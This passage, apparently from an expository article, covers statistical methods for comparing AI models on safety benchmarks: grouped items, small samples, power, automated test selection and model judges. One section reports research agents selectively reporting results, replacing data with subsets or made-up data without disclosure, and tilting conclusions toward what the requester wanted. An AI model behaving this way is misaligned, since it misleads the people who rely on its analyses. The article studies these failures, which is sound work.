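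Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used real answers to measure the effect of grouping. A small mathematics model answered sets of 100 problems drawn from templates. When each problem came from its own template, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.65 points. With ten templates of ten variants each, it was 9.24 points. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the right value only 51% of the time.

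Clustered methods do not fully solve this when there are few groups. Qiu tried resampling whole templates (a cluster bootstrap), but with ten templates the intervals contained the right value only 85% of the time. On a coding benchmark whose 40 tasks all came from one software project, the intervals never contained the right value, because data from one project can't show how much projects differ. Widening the ordinary intervals by a design effect estimated from other data worked much better, with coverage between 93% and 98% on the problem sets drawn from few sources. Coverage was as low as 76% when the score was whether any of 16 attempts succeeded. A team testing its third or fourth model on the same safety benchmark can estimate the design effect from its earlier results.

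### Several runs of each item

Five answers to one prompt form a group too. Miller advises averaging them into one score per prompt, then computing the standard error across prompts. Treating 400 prompts with five answers each as 2,000 independent observations would be pseudoreplication.

Extra runs of each item help, up to a point. The variance of an average score over n items, with K runs of each, is (V + W/K)/n, where V is the variance between items in their long-run scores and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs shrink only the W/K term. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly across items from 0 to 1, two runs per item reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires new items.

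Miller warns against setting the temperature to 0 to remove W, the variance within items. On true-or-false items, a model that would answer correctly 60% of the time at normal temperature may always be correct at temperature 0, and one that would be correct 40% of the time may never be. In another of his examples, every item's expected score becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. Setting the temperature to 0 also changes the behaviour the evaluator is measuring.

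A report should also state which unit it counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, so four in 328 is a rate per prompt. The rate per response matters because responses are what users receive, but readers can't calculate it from the card.

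### How much the choice of test matters

The table collects the p-values for the 400-item example.

| Test | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test | 0.041 | Wrong for this design, ignores the pairing |
| Unpaired z-test with continuity correction | 0.061 | Wrong for the same reason |
| Exact McNemar | 0.023 | Defensible, cautious |
| McNemar with continuity correction | 0.025 | Defensible, close to the exact test |
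| McNemar mid-p | 0.015 | Defensible |
| Paired z-test | 0.014 | Defensible with this many discordant items |
| Paired z-test, variance multiplied by 1.8 | 0.066 | Right if the items are grouped as described, in which case the other six are wrong |

The four defensible tests for ungrouped items all show a significant difference. They agree because they all depend on the same gap of 12 items. For a given number of discordant items, the p-value of each test falls as the split becomes more uneven, so the tests rank the possible results in the same order and differ only in their cut-off for significance.

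This limits how much an evaluator can gain by trying several tests and reporting the most favorable result. If the models don't differ and she reports the smallest p-value from all six tests that ignore grouping, she gets a false positive 6.4% of the time with 24 discordant items and six joint failures. With 25 discordant items, the rate is 4.3%. The psychologists' simulations described earlier gave 9.5% for a free choice between two related outcome measures, which is much more like choosing between two scoring rules than choosing between tests.

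Re-scoring answers changes the measured gap between the models as well as the p-value. If a reviewer re-scores as safe just two of the 18 answers on which only A was unsafe, the exact p-value rises from 0.023 to 0.052. If the evaluator drops the ten unreadable answers discussed earlier, the split becomes 8 to 6 and the p-value rises to 0.79. As long as the test accounts for pairing and grouping, a reviewer would therefore do better to read the discordant answers than to argue about mid-p.

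### Graded harm scores

Tests no longer agree when answers get a harm score, say from 0 to 10. The two usual choices for paired data are the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The t-test assesses the average difference. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and compares the ranks of those that favour A with the ranks of those that favour B. A difference of 8 points counts for more than a difference of 1, but how much more depends only on their ranks.

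Suppose model B is 1 point less harmful than model A on 80 of 100 items and 8 points more harmful on the other 20. B's average harm is 0.8 points higher, and A is significantly safer according to the t-test (p = 0.03). But B is significantly safer according to the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.008), because it does better on so many items. Both calculations are correct, but the tests summarize the same differences in different ways.

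The evaluator has to choose the summary that matches the claim. The Wilcoxon test suits a claim about the typical item. The average is better suited to a claim about serious harm, provided that a step from 8 to 9 means about as much as a step from 1 to 2. If no one will defend that assumption, the evaluator can use McNemar's test to compare the share of answers above a stated severity.

In Arawjo's simulations, both tests kept false positives under control at small sample sizes, so error control is a weak reason to prefer either. He recommends Wilcoxon for graded scores, partly because it is slightly more cautious with few items. But the confidence intervals he recommends are for the average difference, so on data like these, the interval and the p-value in the same report could favour different models. Evaluators who see both results before choosing a test also have room to p-hack.

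### The dispute over small samples

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve almost regardless of how individual scores are distributed. He thinks the theorem is sufficient for benchmarks with many questions, and that bootstrapping (recomputing the result on many random resamples of the data) is usually unnecessary.

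Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many benchmarks people now care about are small. They simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items and known true scores, and checked how often each kind of interval contained them. With 100 items, the normal-theory 95% interval for a single model contained the true score 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons with few items, all the methods they tried except the Bayesian ones did badly.

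The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but safety evaluators mostly work near zero, where the shortfall can be much larger. If a model's true unsafe rate is 1% and the benchmark has 100 items, there is a 37% chance that the model gives no unsafe answers. The normal-theory interval then runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true rate. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The same happens with 1,000 items and a true rate of 0.1%. A rule based on the number of items is therefore unreliable for safety work, and evaluators should look instead at the number of unsafe answers or, in a paired comparison, the number of discordant items.

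For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard formula that gives 0% to 3.7% when 100 items produce no unsafe answers, or a Bayesian interval. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which unsafe rates are plausible before any data are collected, then updates it with the results. It can then give the probability that A's true rate exceeds B's, which a p-value does not. On the 400-item example, their simple version, which ignores the pairing, puts this probability at about 98%. Their default prior makes an unsafe rate of 60% as plausible as one of 1%, which few people believe about a current model. When they checked other patterns of true scores, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on a normal approximation.

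In Arawjo's September 2026 simulations, which cover 15 to 100 items, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case, so he strongly advises against using them below 100 items. On paired safe-or-unsafe data, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even at 100 items. He also found that the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues gets worse beyond about 125 items, possibly because it always draws 10,000 guesses from the prior, and fewer of them land near the answer as the data become more precise.

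He prefers an interval by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price (2012), which adds one imaginary item to each of the two discordant counts and then applies a formula much like the ordinary one. Its coverage was at least 90% in every scenario he tried. A rival formula gave tighter intervals on average, but its coverage dropped to 80% in the worst case. If two models agree on all 50 items, the normal-theory interval for their difference has zero width, while the much more sensible Bonett-Price interval runs from about −5 to +5 points.

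The UK's AISI argues that t-tests on averaged scores discard information about how tasks are grouped into domains and subdomains. This loss matters most when the data are uneven, for example when some tasks always succeed and others never do. AISI's *HiBayES* is a set of hierarchical Bayesian models that estimate effects for AI models, domains and subdomains together, so that a domain with little data borrows information from the others. But when AISI compared two AI models across many subdomains, the hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests found similar differences. The hierarchical model mainly gave a fuller account of the uncertainty, but it also requires the analyst to choose a model structure and priors, which increases the number of possible analyses.

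These authors disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal theory for benchmarks with thousands of items, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. On the 400-item example, the Bonett-Price interval is 0.5 to 5.5 points and the normal-theory interval is 0.6 to 5.4. A reasonable default for paired safe-or-unsafe scores is the Bonett-Price interval with an exact or mid-p McNemar test, because it has no disadvantage on large benchmarks and avoids absurd results on small ones. None of these formulas accounts for grouped items, which need separate treatment.

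### When unsafe answers are rare

A valid test can still miss real differences between models if the benchmark is too small. For a paired comparison, the smallest gap that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 × √(d/n), where n is the number of items and d is the share on which the two models' results differ. With 400 items and d at 6%, this gap is 3.4 points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 test items, uses the same calculation at the stricter 0.01 level, where the multiplier is 3.42. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, so the benchmark can reliably separate two of them only if their scores differ by about 3.6 points or more. The largest gap among them is 2.8 points.

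Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used evaluation suites to detect a halving of the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had a power of 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400, had 18.7%. The highest power was 59.3%, for a 2,100-item version of SafetyBench. These figures are consistent with a one-sided test that looks only for an improvement and treats the two models' answers as unpaired. With a two-sided test, power falls to roughly 14% for AdvBench and 12% for HarmBench.

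Kaur makes clear that the unsafe rates are assumptions. The suites also measure different things, and one uses harmless prompts to test for excessive refusals. At an assumed rate of 8%, half the suites have enough power to detect a halving of that rate. But at 1%, AdvBench would produce about five unsafe answers from one model and two or three from the other, which is too few for any test to be very informative.

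Kaur calculates that a two-sided test with 80% power needs 4,670 prompts per model. Pairing can reduce this to about 1,600, but only in the ideal case where the safer model never fails on an item that the other handles safely. AdvBench, with 520 items, is too small even then. An exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant items, all in the same direction, to get a p-value below 0.05, and AdvBench would supply between two and three on average in that case.

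Putting an upper limit on one model's unsafe rate is much easier than showing that it is safer than another model. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 520 unrelated prompts, its true rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A developer can fairly publish that limit. But the result does not show that the model is safer than its predecessor, even if the predecessor gave three unsafe answers to the same prompts, because the exact McNemar p-value for a split of 3 to 0 is 0.25.

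Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance, as in the earlier example with 200 items per model, because samples with a gap close to or below the true one don't reach significance. Suppose an evaluator compares models with true unsafe rates of 1% and 0.5% on 520 prompts each, using the unpaired two-sided z-test. The smallest significant gap is four unsafe answers from one model and none from the other, or 0.77 percentage points, which is about 1.5 times the true gap of 0.5 points. The average gap across all significant results in the right direction is about 1.3 points, more than 2.5 times the true gap.

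The invented benchmark has a milder version of the same problem. With 24 discordant items, a gap must be at least 3 points to be significant under the exact McNemar test, and 3 points is what the evaluator observed. If the true gap is 2 points, she could only have missed it or overstated it. A repeat of the comparison would need enough items to detect a gap well below 3 points.

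## Letting a rule or a program choose the test

Many people who compare AI models have little training in statistics. They can choose a test by following a written rule or decision tree (guided selection), or they can give the scores to software or an AI agent that chooses and runs the test (automated selection). Both methods should reduce false positives by helping evaluators avoid unsuitable tests and by preventing them from trying several tests and reporting the best result.

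Running several tests and reporting the one with the smallest p-value does little harm. On the invented 400-item benchmark, reporting the smallest of six p-values raised the false positive rate only to 6.4%. Using an unsuitable test can be much worse. An evaluator who ignored that the items came from 80 templates would get false positives about 14% of the time. A tool for choosing tests is therefore most useful if it catches that kind of mistake.

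*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's intelligence (her ability to find and apply good methods) from her integrity (her resistance to pressure for a particular answer). A program that picks the test can make up for a lack of statistical knowledge, but it has much less influence on what the analyst does before she loads the scores or after she reads the output. Forking paths are not clearly a failure of either intelligence or integrity, since a skilled and honest analyst can take one without noticing.

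### What the rule may depend on

A rule can choose the test using only facts known before scoring: the type of score, the number of items, the number of models, and whether the models answered the same items. The choice of test, which Gelman and Loken write as φ, is then the same for every data set y, so it adds nothing to the test's error rate.

A rule can also depend on the scores, for example on whether they follow a bell curve. The choice of test is then a function of the scores, φ(y), as it is under forking paths. But a written rule removes the objection that nobody records what an analyst would have done with different data, because it specifies the test for any data set. Anyone can therefore generate thousands of data sets in which the models do not differ, apply the rule to each, and count how often the whole procedure gives a false positive.

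### How a pre-test affects the main test

The usual score-dependent rule starts with a pre-test, the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether the scores could plausibly have come from a bell curve. If they pass, the analyst uses a paired t-test, and if they fail, a Wilcoxon test. Each main test was designed to have a 5% error rate over all data sets, so using it only on those that the pre-test assigns to it can change that rate.

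Imagine 1,000 comparisons on large benchmarks between models that do not differ, with bell-shaped differences in their harm scores. Each of the two main tests alone would give about 50 false positives. By normal theory, about 40 of these come from the same comparisons, and each test adds about 10 of its own. If the pre-test always picked a test that rejects when at least one does, there would be about 60 false positives. If it always picked a test that does not reject when at least one doesn't, there would be about 40. The false positive rate therefore stays between about 4% and 6%, whatever the pre-test checks. For any two tests that each have a 5% error rate, the ceiling is 10%, reached only if the tests never reject the same data.

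Justine Rochon, Matthias Gondan and Meinhard Kieser (2012), in *To Test or Not to Test*, simulated this kind of procedure for two independent samples. They used a t-test if the samples passed the Shapiro-Wilk test and a Mann-Whitney test, the unpaired counterpart of the Wilcoxon test, if they failed. Pre-testing seriously distorted each main test's error rate among the samples it was used on, but the error rate of the whole procedure stayed within acceptable limits. They concluded that the procedure was formally incorrect but did little harm in the cases they examined.

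Donald Zimmerman (2004) reached a harsher conclusion in *A Note on Preliminary Tests of Equality of Variances*, because one of the tests in his procedure was invalid for the data. Student's t-test assumes that both groups have the same variance, while Welch's version does not. Suppose model A answers 20 items and model B answers 80 different ones, and their harm scores have standard deviations of 3 and 2. If their true averages are equal, Student's test gives a false positive about 12% of the time. Testing for unequal variances first doesn't reliably prevent this, because with so few items the standard F-test misses the difference in more than a third of such comparisons, and the analyst then runs Student's test.

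Zimmerman found that pre-testing did not protect the error rate and usually made it worse. Even Welch's test became less reliable when analysts used it only after a pre-test had indicated it. He recommended using Welch's test whenever the samples differ in size.

Normality pre-tests also work least well on small samples, where they would be most useful. With 20 items, they often miss departures from normality that matter. With thousands of items, they reject normality for almost any graded score, if only because the scores are whole numbers, but the t-test is usually safe at that size because of the central limit theorem.

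A rule can safely use some features of the scores to choose a test. For example, it can choose the exact McNemar test when there are few discordant items and an approximation when there are many. If the models don't differ, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either model, so the number of these items doesn't help predict which model will come out ahead. But a rule can't safely use the direction of the difference. An evaluator who sees which model is ahead and then runs a one-sided test in that direction doubles her false positive rate from 5% to 10%.

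### Four tools and one set of scores

*evalstats*, a Python package by Arawjo, takes a spreadsheet of scores and chooses the interval, the test and any correction for multiple comparisons. It bases these choices only on the type of data, the number of items, the study design and the number of conditions. For two models with paired scores, it runs the mid-p McNemar test if the scores are safe-or-unsafe and a Wilcoxon test if they are graded. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

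An IBM Research tool, described in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025), uses even fewer facts. It chooses the test only from the type of score and whether the scores are paired. It always uses Welch's test for unpaired numeric scores, which avoids the problem that Zimmerman described. If the user ranks the systems by expected quality, the tool can also run one-sided tests or skip some comparisons. The IBM team warns that the stated error rate does not hold if this ranking comes from the scores, and the tool cannot check whether it does.

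*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), a framework for very large evaluations, recommends a test based on the type of metric, the sample size and a Shapiro-Wilk pre-test for normality. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a protocol for software-engineering studies rather than safety, sets one default test for paired data and another for independent data. But the paired default, Wilcoxon, applies only if the differences are "suitably symmetric". If they are markedly asymmetric or the scores are binary, the analyst chooses a suitable test and justifies it, so she has the most freedom after she has seen the scores.

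These rules can lead to different conclusions about which model is safer. In the earlier example with 100 items, model B was 1 point less harmful than model A on 80 items and 8 points more harmful on the other 20. The table applies each tool's published rule to those scores.

| Tool | What the choice depends on | Test for the 100 harm scores | Significantly safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arawjo | Type of score, items, design, number of conditions | Wilcoxon | B |
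| Ackerman and colleagues | Type of score, pairing | Paired t-test | A |
| Mitra | Type of score, items, normality check | Wilcoxon, because the scores fail the check | B |
| Ortin | Design, and the analyst's view of the differences | The analyst decides | Either |

All of this software would be working correctly, but each fixed rule determines whether the typical item or the average harm matters more, without the evaluator's input. An evaluator who tries two tools and keeps the output she prefers is p-hacking, even though using either tool alone would have prevented it. Switching tools offers much less to gain on safe-or-unsafe scores, because the three tools with a fixed rule all use some version of McNemar's test.

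All four rules also leave out whether items share a template, so they can't correct for it. If the 400 items came from 80 templates, *evalstats* would report a p-value of 0.015 instead of 0.066.

Even a complete tree depends on how the user describes the data, as a case study by Ortin shows. He compared two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, running the whole benchmark 30 times with one model and 67 times with the other. His protocol lists giving two models the same problems as an example of paired data. But he treated each complete run as one observation, and the runs were not linked to each other, so the rule led him to the test for independent samples. The success rates differed by 11.0 points, with an interval from 10.3 to 11.6. That interval applies to repeat runs of the same 164 problems. For a claim about new problems, the natural unit would be the problem, and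 the interval would almost certainly be much wider. Both descriptions of the design are accurate, and the evaluator chooses between them before applying the rule.

Ortin's protocol also uses the results to decide how many times to run a model. Sampling stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. This is much safer than stopping when a difference becomes significant, but it can bias the estimate when the unsafe rate is low. Suppose an evaluator runs one prompt at least 30 times and stops when the Wilson interval is at most 12 points wide. If none of the first 30 answers is unsafe, the interval is 11 points wide and she stops, but if one is unsafe, it is 16 points wide and she continues. The extra runs can lower an estimate that starts too high, but she never does the runs that could raise an estimate of zero, so the estimated rate is too low on average. Ortin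 advises researchers to report and assess the stopping rule and the interval's coverage together.

### The end-to-end check of evalstats

Methods that work well separately can fail when software chains them together, so Arawjo tested the package as a whole. He simulated data with known true values, let the package choose every method, and ran its main function 717,600 times. The simulations covered binary, continuous and graded scores, 15 to 1,000 items and 2 to 10 conditions, and some included the package's correction for judge error. The intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, and false positives stayed under control.

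This is good evidence that the automatic choices work together on the kinds of data Arawjo simulated, but weaker evidence for any single situation. The total comes from 7,176 combinations of settings with 100 repetitions each. A test with a true error rate of 5% will usually give one to nine false positives in 100 repetitions, so the result rests on averages over many combinations. The data also came from the same generators Arawjo had used when he chose the methods, so the check provides little evidence about other kinds of data. He is the sole author of the package and the paper, but the simulation code is public and others can rerun it.

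Arawjo compared the *evalstats* package with other methods people might use, on real data. A small model sorted 120 customer-support tickets with each of eight prompts, and Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to imitate a small evaluation. Choosing the prompt with the highest bar on a chart picked a suboptimal one 43% of the time. A refined bootstrap called the BCa method found differences between prompts that were truly tied 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. At least one of the 28 intervals from *evalstats* missed the true difference in only 0.6% of draws. Much of this protection comes from the package being conservative. With 20 tickets, it ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, though this rose to 97% with 80 tickets.

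Everyone who uses an automatic method adopts its author's judgement, and Arawjo and Mitra disagree about bootstrap intervals. Arawjo rejects them for small benchmarks, while Mitra attaches them to every metric and describes BCa as the better version. The difference matters little for the huge evaluations Mitra has in mind, but a user who applies Mitra's framework to a 50-item safety benchmark would probably get intervals that are too narrow.

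Arawjo ran simulations rather than a user study. Each simulated data set appears once, with its scores already fixed, and nobody drops an item, tries another metric or overrides a default. A real user can do all of these things and rerun the analysis in seconds. Mitra's framework has a "replay" mode that applies a new metric to stored answers, so users don't have to pay for new ones. This is useful for fixing bugs, but it also lets users try one scoring rule after another.

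The evaluation of an older tool came closer to testing what happens when people make mistakes. *Tea* (Jun et al., 2019) describes a programming language in which researchers state their design, assumptions and hypothesis, and the software works out which tests are valid. Its choices generally matched those of experts in a set of tutorials, and it avoided false positives that wrong tests would have produced. But Jun and her colleagues simulated only the mistakes of non-experts, so their evaluation does not show whether the software would limit people who go looking for a result.

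### When many people analyse the same data

Competent analysts who gain nothing from a particular answer can still analyze the same data differently and reach different results. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

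Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates and conclusions varied widely. Breznau's group then coded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but those decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

A program that picked the significance test would not have removed most of these differences, since many of the choices were about which variables and models to use. But the studies measure disagreement, not false positives. Nobody knows the true effect in either data set, so the teams that found an effect may have been right.

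### AI agents as analysts

An AI agent can make all of these choices, from cleaning the data to writing the conclusion. In principle, it could follow a fixed plan more closely than a person, but it can also try more analyses in a few minutes than a person would in a week.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, behavioural data on 100 people and asking whether there were any interesting patterns. It tested all pairs of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). If no variables in a data set are related, the smallest of 51 independent p-values averages 1/52, which is also 0.019, and just 11 variables make 55 pairs. The agent did disclose that it had searched all the pairs, but a reader who saw only the p-value would have thought the evidence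 much stronger than it was.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for selective reporting in two systems that automate research from idea to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They took five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, from each of 20 projects. They then reversed only the results on the test set, the data researchers should keep back for a final check, so the candidate with the best results during development had the worst test results, and vice versa. A system that ignored the test set would have made the same selections as before.

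| System and candidate | Selected with original results | Selected with test results reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2, best in development | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in development | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in development | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The test results therefore influenced both systems, but not equally. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the best final result about half the time, although that candidate had done worst in development. Agent Laboratory still chose the best candidate in development more often than any other, but much less often than before. Letting final results affect which experiment gets reported amounts to p-hacking, even without any intention to deceive. An agent would do the same in a safety comparison if it tried five scoring rules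 and kept the one that showed the widest gap between models. These 2025 systems were built on older models, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. But part of the problem is that the design shows test results to the component that selects experiments, and a better model would not change that.

Some of the systems' arbitrary choices did not depend on results. When Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid metrics, Agent Laboratory used only shape-weighted accuracy in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, whether or not it gave the more favorable result. It chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. The choice was poorly reasoned, but it would not by itself raise the false positive rate.

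Other choices were harder to detect. In one experiment, researchers corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could expect at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. Three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The program had sometimes replaced the dataset with a subset of it or with made-up data, and its papers did not always disclose this. An automated checker correctly judged whether a paper had such problems 51% of the time when it read only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

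The wording of the request matters too. In a recent experiment, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each tested the immigration hypothesis twenty times on survey data like the data Breznau's teams had used. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for programmers that summarizes the work, reports that asking for confirmation raised the share of conclusions supporting the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agents ran the same statistical analysis but reported different results from it, apparently by leaving out a decision rule rather than loosening it. Vaughan's account is second-hand, but if it is right, a perfect tool for choosing the test would have made little difference.

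### Designs that count every test

One way to restrain an agent is to give it no means of running a test off the record. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, describes a system in which every hypothesis test must go through a single operation that also updates an error budget. The budget controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The p-value threshold for test number t is:

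αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γₜ₋τ

Here α is the target rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and the γ's are weights that shrink over time and add up to 1. The sum runs over the times τ of earlier discoveries, so each discovery makes later tests easier to pass for a while. In Sargsyan's example, α is 0.05 and W₀ is 0.005. A p-value of 0.00009 passes the first threshold, 0.00027, which raises the next threshold to 0.0025. The next p-value, 0.048, fails, although it would have passed an ordinary test. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, this method kept the false discovery rate near 1%, while testing each hypothesis at 0.05 gave a rate of 41%.

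The agent doesn't choose the statistical test either. A fixed program runs it on data that the agent's code should never see. Sargsyan built a sandbox that removes that data from the agent's file system during development, but the current release doesn't yet connect the sandbox to the rest of the system. The sandbox also can't hide a public benchmark that the agent already knows or can get from a software library. This is a serious limitation for safety work because many safety benchmarks are public.

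This protection makes real differences harder to detect. The invented benchmark's 18-to-6 split, with a p-value of 0.023, would fail as the first test in such a system, which would require a split of at least 22 to 2. Each hypothesis also needs its own portion of the data, because the agent chooses new hypotheses after seeing earlier results. If ten comparisons divided the 400 items equally, each would get 40, and the smallest gap it could reliably detect would be about 11 points, which is larger than either model's unsafe rate. The system also counts only the tests run inside it, so an evaluator can still report selectively by starting a second session with a fresh budget and mentioning only that one.

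### A trial that would settle the question

None of the four papers on test-selection tools measures whether evaluators who use the tool report fewer false differences. A randomized trial could measure this, but the organisers would first need comparisons with known answers. They could run one model twice on the same items and present the results as models A and B, so that any claimed difference would be a false positive. In other comparisons, they could replace a known share of safe answers with unsafe ones, to check that a method with few false positives can still detect real differences.

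Evaluators would receive the raw answers, several reasonable scoring rules and a list of harm categories, and would have to write one headline conclusion. The trial would independently vary whether software chooses the test and whether the organisers fix the scoring rule, exclusions and main comparison in advance. This would separate the benefit of automating the choice of test from the benefit of fixing the other choices. The organisers would also tell some evaluators, chosen at random, that the client expects model B to be safer. They would record every analysis, but the main outcome would be the share of pairs of identical models that evaluators declare different.

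The trial would need about 435 independent comparisons of identical models in each group to detect a fall in that share from 10% to 5% with 80% power, or about 75 in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 5%. AI agents could complete that many cheaply, provided each run used fresh data. People would be slower and more expensive, but the trial would still need some of them, because a prompt describing what the client expects may not affect an agent the way a real client affects a person.

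## Comparing models when another model does the scoring

A statistical test takes each score as given. For open-ended answers, the scores usually come from a model judge, a language model that reads an item and an answer and decides whether the answer is unsafe. The evaluator picks the judge model and its version, writes its instructions, and often sets a threshold, such as counting an answer as unsafe when the judge rates its harm at 5 or more out of 10. Three judge models, four prompts and three thresholds make 36 sets of scores for the same stored answers. McNemar's test can be run on any of the 36, but its result doesn't account for the verdicts that another prompt would have changed. Re-scoring the invented benchmark and replacing Gringras's keyword classifier both showed that these scoring choices give an evaluator far more room to change the result than the choice of test does.

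### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Every judge makes mistakes, and the damage depends on whether they fall equally on both models. Let u be a model's true unsafe rate, s the share of its unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of its safe answers that the judge wrongly flags. Then:

measured unsafe rate = u × s + (1 − u) × f

If the judge catches the same share s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags the same share f of safe ones for both models, the measured gap is (s − f) times the true gap. For example, if a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, true unsafe-answer rates of 6% and 3% are measured as 7.3% and 4.6%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.6, so the evaluator needs more items to detect it. If the true gap is zero, it stays at zero.

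Now suppose both models have a true rate of 5%, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of A's safe answers and only 1% of B's, perhaps because A describes the danger bluntly before refusing. The measured rates are 7.35% and 5.45%, and the 1.9-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. The table shows how often an unpaired z-test at the 0.05 level would call the two models different if each answered a separate set of items.

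| Items per model | Same errors on both models | More false alarms on model A |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 5% | over 99.9% |

Enlarging the benchmark makes this problem worse, although it helps with most of the problems in earlier sections. The added items narrow the confidence interval around a measured gap that is wrong.

### How often judge scores lead to wrong conclusions

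*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such errors on a large scale. The title refers to wrong conclusions caused by how a researcher sets up a language model, whether by accident or on purpose. The researchers took 37 social science labelling tasks that already had human labels, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. An unpaired safety comparison has the same structure,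 except that the two groups are responses from two AI models and the labels are safety verdicts.

When the human labels showed no significant difference, the models' labels showed one 26% to 33% of the time, depending on the model. When the human labels did show a significant difference, the models' labels missed it in 32% to 59% of cases and showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in another 4% to 16%. The paper's headline risk of 31% to 50% averages false findings with missed and reversed ones, so it is not a false positive rate.

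Using a larger model mainly reduced missed differences. These fell from 59% with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 32% with the 70-billion-parameter one, but false positives stayed at 26%. Labels assigned at random gave false positives only about 8% of the time. This fits the calculation above, because random errors affect both groups equally, while a capable model's errors can depend on the group.

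Some of these false positives may be real differences. Baumann and colleagues treated the result from human labels as the truth, so a real difference with p = 0.06 under human labels and p = 0.04 under a model's labels counted as a false positive. The false positive rate rose to nearly 70% for hypotheses just above the 0.05 threshold. But it was also high for hypotheses far from the threshold, so borderline cases can't explain all of the false positives.

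The study also shows that an evaluator could often get a false positive by searching across models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%, compared with 6.4% for choosing among six tests on the invented benchmark. Part of this gap comes from the number of tries. Seven models with five prompts make 35 tests, and 35 independent tests would give at least one false positive 83% of the time.

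Careful prompting offered little protection. Whether a prompt was detailed or brief, and whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the researchers' regression could explain. No style of prompt was reliably safer, though changing the prompt can still flip a particular result. Higher accuracy helped more, but in one task a set-up with an F1 score (which combines missed and false labels) of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

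The researchers then compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available, without further correction, left false positives at 30% to 38%. Using only 100 human labels lowered them to about 10%. Two statistical corrections also reduced false positives, and one reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest combined risk on average, at about 20%.

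These models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks was a safety benchmark. A current judge with a precise rubric may well make fewer errors. But the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which made their tasks easier in one respect than real scoring.

### What sways a judge of safety

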